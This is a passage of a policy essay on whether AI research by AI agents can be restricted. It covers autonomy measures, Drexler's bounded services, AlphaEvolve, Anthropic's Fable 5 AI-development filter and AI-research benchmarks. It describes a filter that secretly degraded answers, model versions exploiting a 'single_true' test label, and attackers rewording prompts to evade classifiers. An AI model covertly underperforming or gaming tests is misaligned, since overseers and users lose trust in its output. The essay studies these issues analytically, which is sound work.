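A restriction would also need a way to recognise a sufficiently capable agent. Takayuki Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is the computing power used in training. He objects that agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do after training, while working on a task. Counting that computation instead would not be easy, because agents can store and reuse results, and several agents can share the work.

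Osogami would rather measure autonomy directly, by the number of consecutive actions an agent takes without human approval. If experience had shown that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very little risk, a regulator could allow 100, then wait for more experience before extending the limit. An agent's operator can record its actions, but nobody can observe all their effects on the world. It is hard to decide what counts as one action. A command to run a file is a single action, even if the file trains a new model for a week. The simplest form of the rule also treats a hundred actions of bookkeeping the same as a hundred actions of AI research.

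### Research without a general agent

Drexler's alternative is to automate AI research with separate services, each doing one bounded job. A company could do this because the research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and none of them requires universal competence. The services could then help to build better services, so the feedback loop would run through the whole collection, with no single system improving itself. Drexler describes general agents as "products—not components" of such a process.

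A service with a bounded task may still use a great deal of knowledge. A translation program might draw on history, psychology and chemistry, but it takes in one text, produces another and stops. Drexler also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. Humans combine the two, but a developer can train an AI system, freeze it and release a copy that learns nothing further. Drexler defines general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, so under his definition it could belong to the process that develops AI systems and not to any of the systems it produces.

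Drexler meant this to be reassuring. People could guide the services and test each stable product before releasing it, so they could have very rapid progress without building an agent that might escape their control. He accepted that advanced services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent. If he is right that research doesn't need general agents, a rule against them would sacrifice little, but it would also do little to slow the research.

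Drexler's model has been a poor forecast so far. He expected that putting research skills inside one agent would add difficulty and bring no compensating advantage. Instead, a single large language model turned out to be able to write code, read papers and interpret results, and the leading companies built their research agents on such models. Some of the structure he described has reappeared in systems built on these models. The Claude agents that outdid two human researchers worked as a group, but each ran on a general model.

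Narrow services could sustain the loop on their own only if they handled nearly all of the work, because any work left to people limits the overall speed. They would even have to handle the work that connects one task to the next, such as noticing that a result looks suspicious or realising that the team has been measuring the wrong thing. General agents have the advantage here because such work is varied and hard to specify in advance. A collection of narrow programs could speed up AI research, but it would probably leave this connecting work to people.

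### Five test cases

The following ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Ability to do AI research | Easy to classify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Low | Low | None | Yes, narrow |
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | High within a game, otherwise none | Very low | None | Yes, narrow |
| Search program for algorithms (AlphaEvolve) | Medium | Medium | High, for tasks with an automatic score | No |
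| Commercial coding agent | Medium to high, depending on the user | High | High, if it has enough chips | No |
| Frontier model running experiments inside its own company | High | High | Highest of the five | Yes, general |

Narrow applications such as AlphaFold and Stockfish pose little danger. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure, and a biologist decides what to do with it. Biologists can adapt it to related tasks, but none of those is AI research. Mateusz's essay *Bounded AI might be viable*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, cites AlphaFold as an existing AI that brings large benefits and will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

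AlphaEvolve is the hardest case. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes it as a coding agent for discovering algorithms. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any attempt. Google's Gemini language models then propose changes to the program. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, and keeps the best working ones as the starting point for further changes.

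AlphaEvolve found, among other things, a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had sped up the training of one of its own parts, a small instance of the feedback loop. But the loop was weak. The two percentages imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. At the pace Tadepalli estimates for AI as a whole, the field becomes 1% more efficient every four days.

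AlphaEvolve has also produced larger gains, including a scheduling rule that frees 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips, and reports that the payments firm Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

AlphaEvolve searches by itself, but it depends on people to set its goals and judge whether the results are any good. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a single job that generated and tested about 2,500 designs for probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. Nobody had to approve each design. The researchers still built the test environment, ran a small trial, worked out why the designs did worse on fresh data than on the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising, and fixed bottlenecks before and after the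 larger run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, found that experts spent many months refining the goals they gave it as hidden constraints came to light.

Whether AlphaEvolve counts as general is just as hard to settle. Google DeepMind now calls it a "versatile, general-purpose system". The logistics company FM Logistic used it to make warehouse routes 10.4% more efficient, and Google Cloud quotes the retailer Coolblue on how it improved purchasing decisions. Route planning is a standard example of the harmless narrow applications that the proposal would leave alone, and the same product also speeds up the training of AI models. However, AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score automatically. Google could argue that it is a specialised optimiser under human direction, a regulator could cite Google's marketing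 as evidence that it is general, and the outcome would depend on the wording of the law.

A commercial coding agent is general in practice, because someone who can write software can make a computer do almost anything. But in March 2025, Aguirre listed advanced coding assistants as "Tool AI", his term for useful systems that people can reliably control. Mateusz, also writing in early 2025, thought a software-writing agent could count as bounded if its makers barred it from improving itself. Both views have become harder to defend now that such agents do much of the AI companies' own programming. A bar on self-improvement is also hard to apply, because repairing a training script takes the same skill as repairing a payment system. A shortage of chips is what keeps most customers from doing serious AI research with these agents.

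When a company uses its own frontier model to run training experiments, it gives the model the code, the chips and permission to launch them. Everyone who supports the proposal would want the restriction to cover this use. Yet the model may be the same one that customers use through a coding agent such as Claude Code. A law that classified software alone could not distinguish the two cases, so it would also have to depend on what the owner lets the software do.

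### Measuring generality

The simplest way to measure generality is to test a system in many fields. MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, was an early example. By early 2025 the best models scored about 90%, which Aguirre compares to the level of an expert in each subject. No human could match that across all 57. But such exams mostly measure knowledge, and an average score hides how uneven AI abilities are. Mateusz notes that o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, could answer questions at doctoral level but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after an explanation.

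A second approach is to measure transfer, meaning how well a system performs on tasks unlike those it was trained on. This is closer to what Drexler and Aguirre mean by generality. Aguirre defines a narrow system as one that needs retraining for each new task, and a general system as one that can learn new tasks as it works. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tests for something like this. OpenAI's o3 reportedly reached human level on it, and Aguirre estimates that the model used between 10^21 and 10^22 arithmetic operations on each puzzle. With less computation it would presumably have scored lower, so a regulator would need to know how much computation a model used as well as its transfer score.

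For systems like AlphaEvolve, the amount of human work needed to set up a new task may be a better measure of generality than the score. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics and could set up most of the experiments within hours. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, specialised in matrix multiplication, and the company never managed to extend it to other problems. By this measure AlphaEvolve is far more general than AlphaTensor, but a person still has to write a new evaluator for each task, whereas a coding agent can often write its own.

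Any measure of breadth depends on what counts as a different task. AlphaEvolve looks very broad because it has worked on chips, warehouses, power grids and DNA sequencing, but it could also be described as doing one thing, improving a program against a score. If that made it narrow, ChatGPT would be narrow too, since a language model only predicts text. Aguirre rejects that reasoning for language models because predicting text well requires so many different abilities. To treat both systems consistently, a regulator would have to count the fields in which each gets results. Even then, a system could score high for breadth without being good at AI research.

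### Narrow products built on general models

Many products that look narrow run on general models. A company might sell an assistant that only writes letters for hospitals, built from a general language model with a set of instructions, a few templates and a filter that blocks other requests. Mateusz distinguishes the abilities of a model from those of the whole system around it. Scaffolding adds abilities, and monitoring or filters can remove some, so the system can do more or less than the model alone. The whole system determines what happens in the world, so it seems the natural thing to regulate.

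But the limits on such a product may be easy to remove. The company could turn its letter writer into a coding agent by changing the instructions and adding a few tools, without further training. Mateusz also points out that a capable enough model can get around limits that developers add after training. A law could classify the underlying model instead, but it would cover thousands of ordinary products and break the promise to leave narrow applications alone. A compromise would be to classify a system by what it could do after modest extra work, such as a week of engineering with no retraining. Developers might also try to remove the ability to do AI research from the model itself, if that proves possible.

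AlphaEvolve is a fairly narrow program built around a general model, and the program is easier to reproduce than the model. Within three weeks of Google's announcement, a programmer had released an open-source version, OpenEvolve. Either program would lose most of its power without a language model to propose changes. This complicates Drexler's objection, because the best-known narrow system that speeds up AI research depends on a general model. Restrictions on general models would therefore cover it, but restrictions on general agents might not.

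### How far the difference tracks the danger

If the aim is to prevent a loss of control, the line between general agents and narrow applications is in roughly the right place. The protein predictor and the chess engine are rightly on the safe side because neither can do anything outside its field. Some general agents on the other side are too weak to be dangerous, but setting a minimum level of ability would exclude most of them from the restriction.

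The line between general agents and narrow applications is less suitable if the aim is to prevent runaway research. In late 2026, most of the speed-up in research appears to come from general agents, which complete a growing share of Anthropic's research under only high-level supervision. By comparison, AlphaEvolve's best-documented contribution to Gemini was the 1% saving in training time. But a restriction could change those proportions. A company that could no longer use a general research agent might comply with the law by adopting Drexler's design, dividing the work among many bounded services with people approving each handover. The approvals would slow the company down, but nobody has measured by how much.

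A lawmaker could close this gap by covering any system that does a substantial share of AI research, even a narrow one. Generality would then be more useful for deciding which systems to exempt than for defining which are dangerous. A program that reads medical scans cannot transfer to other work and does no AI research, so a regulator could clear it quickly. The regulator would need to look more closely at how well AlphaEvolve and the coding agents do AI research and who is using them for it.

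## Can help with AI research be blocked while the rest of a general model stays useful?

AI companies sell the same general models to all kinds of customers, so one way to restrict AI research without banning those models would be to block only that use. A bank would keep its coding agent, but the agent would decline to help build the next frontier model. The main practical objection is that AI research needs no special skill, only programming, mathematics and the ability to run an experiment and interpret the result, which customers in other fields also pay for. If nobody can separate a model's ability to do AI research from these general abilities, a company must either weaken the model for everyone or find out what each customer is using it for.

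### Do abilities rise together?

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) compared the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Some models were stronger in mathematics or programming than their overall level would suggest, but these differences were much smaller than the differences in overall level.

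Anthropic's recent releases fit this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company gave Claude Opus 5.5 stricter biology filters than Opus 5 because the newer model was more capable in biology. Unlike Opus 5, Opus 5.5 also has filters on advanced AI development.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers usually make a model larger and train it on more data of every kind. Its abilities would then rise together even if a developer could separate them. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together, though neither depends on the other. A better test is to try to remove one ability and see what happens to the rest.

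### Removing one ability

Developers can leave certain material out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small language models. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

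Developers apply unlearning after training, and it has been hard to make it last. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found one reason in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information was still there. Such retraining is mainly a risk for models that anyone can download, since customers who use a model through a company's servers usually can't retrain it freely.

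The ability to help with AI research would probably be harder to remove from a general model than knowledge of biological weapons. Few customers need to know how to make a virus more dangerous, but nearly all of them need a model that can program, which AI research also requires. Even if a developer filtered every machine learning paper out of the training data, the finished agent could still find and read those papers with a browser. Filtering out programming as well would remove most of what customers pay for.

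An AI company might still be able to leave some knowledge that few customers need out of its public model, such as how to keep tens of thousands of chips synchronized during a training run. But its own researchers need that knowledge, so the company would have to train a separate model for them. Training one model and checking what customers ask it to do is much cheaper, and Anthropic tried this in June 2026.

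### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released its most capable model so far in two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, says both have the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, while the public got Fable 5 with additional classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train another model on Claude's outputs, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

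A fourth restriction, which appeared only in the system card, applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest phase of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and AI chip design.

Users would not know when this restriction applied to them. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adding a steering vector, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They also included parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a form of extra training that takes little compute and adjusts only a small set of numbers in the model. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that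 the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company did not estimate how much worse the answers would be.

Anthropic gave two reasons at first. First, it was concerned about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe these risks were. Second, its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a written rule does little to stop those most willing to break it.

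Anthropic added a third reason after the protests began. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that runs them well. Anthropic did not want Claude to erode that advantage, for example by helping foreign adversaries get more out of their own chips.

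Anthropic dropped the secrecy on 10 June, a day after the release. Requests that triggered the filter would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in the other categories, and companies that connect their own software to Claude would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to get right because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could be narrower and would allow an earlier release. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also warned that users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the filter flags by mistake.

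### The objections

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available language models, objected most to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without the user's knowledge is "categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer trust the best available model in his field. Anthropic's reversal settled only part of his complaint. His *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* argues that science depends on many independent people testing one another's ideas, so it can't advance inside a few companies. He wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profit researchers access without the filter. That would require checking who they are, which AI companies could do.

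Safety researchers had a similar problem. They rely heavily on coding agents, and some of their experiments involve training models, which can look like frontier development. With a hidden limit, a researcher whose experiment failed would not have known whether the idea was bad or the limit had weakened the agent's help. Anyone measuring Fable 5's abilities would not have known whether the limit had lowered its scores. A visible filter largely removes this doubt, even if it flags more requests.

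Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Blocking a rival's training software could both reduce a real danger and protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell from the filter which purpose mattered more.

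Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that AI research can't be separated from other research. Researchers who study cancer or Alzheimer's disease now build AI models as part of their work, so a limit on AI development could weaken medical research too. Anthropic answered that its filter targeted only frontier language models and would not affect the vast majority of machine-learning work. Whether the filter could do that in practice depended on its accuracy.

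Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai thought Anthropic was restricting the wrong people. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argued that a company that wants to slow self-improving AI should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said the frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", and the leader would not increase its power over the rest. But a company in second place could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would move the frontier. Howard, who does not want to slow AI research at all, made a stronger point when he noted that Anthropic's filter did not restrict Anthropic.

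### The case for the restriction

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the restriction but not the secrecy. He thinks Anthropic had legitimate safety and commercial reasons for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable. He estimates that the filters together sent about 5% of ordinary requests to Opus 4.8. Without them, he says, Anthropic probably would not have released Fable, and customers would have used Opus 4.8 for everything.

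Mowshowitz also explains why a visible filter has to be broader. An attacker can see from the notice whether an attempt has failed, and can reword the request until no notice appears. The UK AI Security Institute has demonstrated an automated attack that improves its prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. To make such rewording less likely to work, a company has to block many requests that merely resemble the ones it is worried about. An attacker learns much less from a hidden limit, because a slightly worse answer is hard to distinguish from an ordinary one.

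He still considers the hidden version worse overall. The original text, which Mowshowitz quotes, promised "minimal behavioral impact" outside frontier development, but users could not check this. If the filter affected 0.03% of requests and made people suspicious of 3%, most of the damage would come from the suspicion. He would accept a visible filter that triggered ten times as often.

Anthropic has since begun charging customers for requests that its AI-development filter refuses, even when they receive no answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. The charge can't be much of a deterrent by itself. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, an attacker could test 10,000 prompts of 400 tokens each for $40. But customers had to let Anthropic keep their Fable data for 30 days, so the attempts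 would leave a record, and thousands of refusals from one account would be easy to spot.

### Why even an accurate filter makes many mistakes

A filter for something rare will flag many innocent requests even if it is very accurate. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is an attempt to develop a frontier model, and that a filter catches 99% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other requests. In a million requests, the filter would catch 99 of the 100 real attempts and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent requests, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

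The table shows how this changes with the rate of wrong flags, still assuming that the filter catches 99% of the real targets.

| Innocent requests wrongly flagged | Correct flags per million requests | Wrong flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |

Anthropic originally estimated that 0.03% of requests would be flagged, or 300 per million. Even if all of these flags were wrong, the rate of wrong flags would be about 0.03%, less than a third of the 0.1% in the example. But if only 100 requests per million were real targets, at least 200 of the 300 flags would be wrong. The estimate was for the hidden version, and Anthropic expected the visible one to make more mistakes.

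The filters did make some mistakes. A reader of Lambert's newsletter reported that Fable flagged a question about why few researchers had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. The filters in other categories were cruder. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic fixed this within days. By September, Anthropic measured few false positives in the AI-development category. But if real targets are very rare, even a few false positives could be most of what the filter catches.

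Agents make the problem worse because one job can involve hundreds of requests. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 10% of jobs with 100 requests will be flagged at least once. The classifiers also check the files and web pages that an agent reads, so a paper on training methods could trigger a flag even if the user asked about something else. After a flag in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

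Wrongly flagging a request does little harm when another good model answers it. The harm would be much greater if a law required an outright refusal, and greater still if the user lost their account or was investigated as a result.

Companies could make fewer mistakes by judging accounts over time instead of single requests. Suppose an ordinary customer and an AI developer each send 1,000 requests, and a tenth of the developer's requests concern frontier training. With the filter in the example, the ordinary customer would get about one flag and the developer about 100. The two would be easy to tell apart unless the developer spread the work over many accounts. Frontier development takes sustained work, so it should be easier to detect this way than a single dangerous question about biology.

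### What Anthropic and OpenAI block now

Anthropic has kept the restriction in Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the target as a narrow set of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, chip design and writing kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip, and a well-written one can make the chip much more useful for training. The kernel example fits the company's national-security argument well, but its documentation for programmers defines the blocked category as help with developing "competing AI models", which is closer to the commercial argument.

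Most AI research lies outside these examples. If the team in the earlier case wants to add worked solutions to its training data, an agent could probably generate the solutions, train small models on them and compare the results without triggering the filter. The final training run on thousands of chips would be more likely to trigger it. Anthropic can allow most ordinary machine learning because it blocks tasks that matter mainly to companies training very large models. It has not found a way to separate AI research as a whole from other programming.

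Anthropic's biology filter gives an idea of what a broader filter on AI research would do. The company narrowed the biology filter in August, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. If Anthropic tried to block every request that could advance AI research, Fable might become just as unusable for professional machine learning, including at hospitals and banks. Anthropic gives vetted cybersecurity and biology users more access, but its help pages describe no equivalent programme for AI researchers, which Lambert had asked for.

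The filter also withholds only the best model's advantage over the substitute that answers blocked requests. Requests about frontier development first went to Opus 4.8 and now go to Opus 5, which has no such filter and is better than Opus 4.8 in every area. Blocked developers still get help from a strong agent, and that help improves each time Anthropic upgrades the substitute. The filter delays access to the best model but sets no lasting limit on what customers can do.

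Anthropic appears to be unusual in blocking such requests. It describes its contractual ban on building competing models as standard in the industry, but enforcing that ban with a filter goes further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes extensive protections against cyberattacks but mentions no limit on help with AI research. If only one company filters these requests, developers can use another company's model. They can also run an openly available model on their own chips, where no other company sees the requests.

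### Customers and the company itself

Fable 5's filter shows that a company can block a narrow group of AI-development requests while leaving most of a general model's uses intact. It is unclear how much the filter slows developers down, because Anthropic has not reported whether those it blocked gave up, found a way around the filter or did the same work with Opus. A company could get some evidence by timing experienced engineers as they build part of a training system with the filter on and with it off.

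The filter also doesn't limit what Anthropic does with its own models, which carry out a growing share of its research. The company should be able to detect this kind of use easily, since it knows which of its staff do AI research and which chips they use. If 90% of a research team's requests concerned frontier development, the filter in the example would correctly flag 891,000 of every million requests and wrongly flag about 100. A company could therefore build an accurate filter for its own researchers far more easily than for its customers, but it has much less reason to do so.

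## How can testers tell whether an agent is able to do AI research?

A filter like the one on Fable 5 screens customers' requests. Restricting the agents themselves by law would require finding out what each agent can do, and the obvious way is to give it a piece of AI research and score the result. AI companies and outside testers already do this. They have to choose a task, decide how much time and computing power the agent may use, find human results for comparison, and write a scoring rule. All of these choices affect the score. For example, an agent can outperform experts under one time limit and do worse than them under another.

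### One task from start to score

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the model it released in September, describes a test named NanoGPT that resembles a small part of the work on a real training run. The agent gets one H100, a type of chip that AI companies use for training, and a working program that trains a small language model. The agent must change the program so that the model reaches a target perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before, in as little training time as possible.

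As in Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up training code, the agent changes the program, runs it and times the result, again and again. It might find that the chip sits idle while it waits for data, or that the program adjusts the model too cautiously at each step. Some changes backfire: if each step takes half as long but the model needs three times as many steps, training becomes slower overall. At the end the agent hands in a training script, and its score is the share of the original training time that the script saves:

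score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time

If the original program takes 60 minutes and the agent's version takes 30, the score is 0.5. The best human solution scores about 0.72, making it 3.6 times as fast as the original. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI notes that such a small setup does not show whether an agent could design and run training at the frontier.

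This way of scoring hides large differences near the top. A script that is 10 times as fast as the original scores 0.9, and one that is 50 times as fast scores 0.98. Anthropic's test avoids this by reporting the speed-up itself. Legislators might not realise that raising a pass mark from 0.9 to 0.95 would require twice the speed.

Testers also have to check that the agent earned its score. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model was given groups of five proteins and had to pick out the ones that bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that only one protein in each group bound to the target, because a label in the test software contained "single_true".

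### The early tests and how they aged

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, compares agents with 61 human experts on seven research engineering problems. The agents of that time made quick gains and then stopped improving. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

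OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, tested agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. The best agent won at least a bronze medal in 17% of the contests with one attempt at each, and in 34% with eight attempts. In PaperBench (2025), OpenAI asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent scored 21%. On a smaller set of papers, researchers with doctoral-level training reached 41% after 48 hours.

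All three tests are now mainly of historical interest. METR absorbed RE-Bench into a larger set of tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an expanded version of that set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models do so well that their scores barely differ. OpenAI has dropped PaperBench from its current suite and replaced the MLE-bench contests that had become too easy or uninformative. The revised MLE-bench has 72 problems, some from 2026, and ranks each solution against a pool of strong ones that OpenAI generated automatically, so a score no longer shows how an agent compares with people.

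OpenAI has also retired two internal tests. Monorepo-Bench, which required changes to the company's code, was becoming saturated. OPQA contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test's conditions, so flaws in the test may have caused some of the failures.

### Inventing a method

Most of these tests tell the agent what to build. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) designed *ResearchGym* to test whether an agent can also come up with the idea. They narrowed 1,387 papers that major AI conferences had singled out in 2025 down to five. They removed the new method from each paper's code but left the data, the scoring program and the older methods it had beaten. The agent has to invent its own method. The lower bar is to beat the older methods, and the upper bar is the paper's own result.

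In one of the five tasks, the agent looks for a better way to split materials-science text into the small units that a language model reads. It gets 12 hours, $10 worth of model use and a results table with blanks to fill in. The agent can run a grading program at any time to check its method on 12 sub-tasks, such as finding the names of materials in a text.

An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs and completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks. In that run, it also beat the published solution. In the other runs, it tended to trust weak ideas too much and manage its time badly, and it made little progress after about nine hours. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that used slightly newer models also excelled occasionally but failed often.

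These were all 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The gap between the best run and the average run still matters, because a company can repeat an experiment and keep the best result. An agent with a 1-in-15 chance of succeeding at a task would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 independent attempts. At ResearchGym's budget of $10 to $20 a run, those attempts would cost at most $900. Such an agent could therefore do useful research on tasks where a computer can identify the successful attempts.

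### Time horizons

Tadepalli estimated the speed of automation using task lengths from METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures them. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

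METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for any success rate *p* is:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, a *β* of 1 has a horizon of 4 hours at 80% reliability and about 10 minutes at 99%. In a law, "able to do 16-hour tasks" could therefore mean very different things depending on the reliability required. METR does not publish horizons for 99%, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

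An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, by how long they take people. People often mistake it for the length of time the agent can work by itself, but the agent may finish a task several times faster than a person. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

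The figures also depend on which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, increased the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. The change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and reduced the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected earlier results too. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

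METR's method still gives the best picture of how fast agents have improved, because it covers models from 2019 onwards on one scale. It works less well for measuring exactly how capable a new model is, because the tasks are too easy for the strongest models.

### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI introduced its current suite of five tests with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and used it again for Astra. The suite includes NanoGPT and the revised MLE-bench. In another test, KernelGen 1P, the agent must write fast kernels for OpenAI's own chips. In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours and one H100 to make a small, openly available model better at mathematics, programming or using software tools. The agent scores 0 if the model doesn't improve and 1 if the model matches the developers' own finished version. An AI judge gives a 0 to any attempt it classifies as cheating, such as training the model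 on the test questions.

The fifth test is the closest to a researcher's daily work. It consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In six cases, the agent has to notice that a model is misbehaving, or that its training setup is faulty, without being told what to look for. Astra scored 78%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI says this is below the level it associates with its first threshold.

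A test with only 41 problems is too small to set a precise threshold. If these bugs are a random sample of all the bugs such a team encounters, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 88%. A model that solved three more of the problems might therefore be no better than Astra.

### The thresholds in company policies

The leading AI companies have safety policies that name capability thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind's wording below comes from its 2025 framework.

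| Company and level | What the AI can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
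| Anthropic | Double the rate of AI progress, compared with 2018 to 2024 | Published reports on the risk and the safeguards, but no automatic halt |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with still tighter security |

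Most of these thresholds describe an effect on a company or on the whole field, and none is a test score, so somebody has to judge whether a set of scores indicates that effect. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own leaders advises on the safeguards.

Outsiders can find the judgement hard to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed that family of models below High for self-improvement, and in September the company reached the same verdict on Astra. Five days later, OpenAI said that its agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). The verdict and the statement are compatible if most of the agents' work is routine. But the High threshold concerns how much help researchers get, and the amount of work agents do seems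 to bear on that more directly than a debugging score does.

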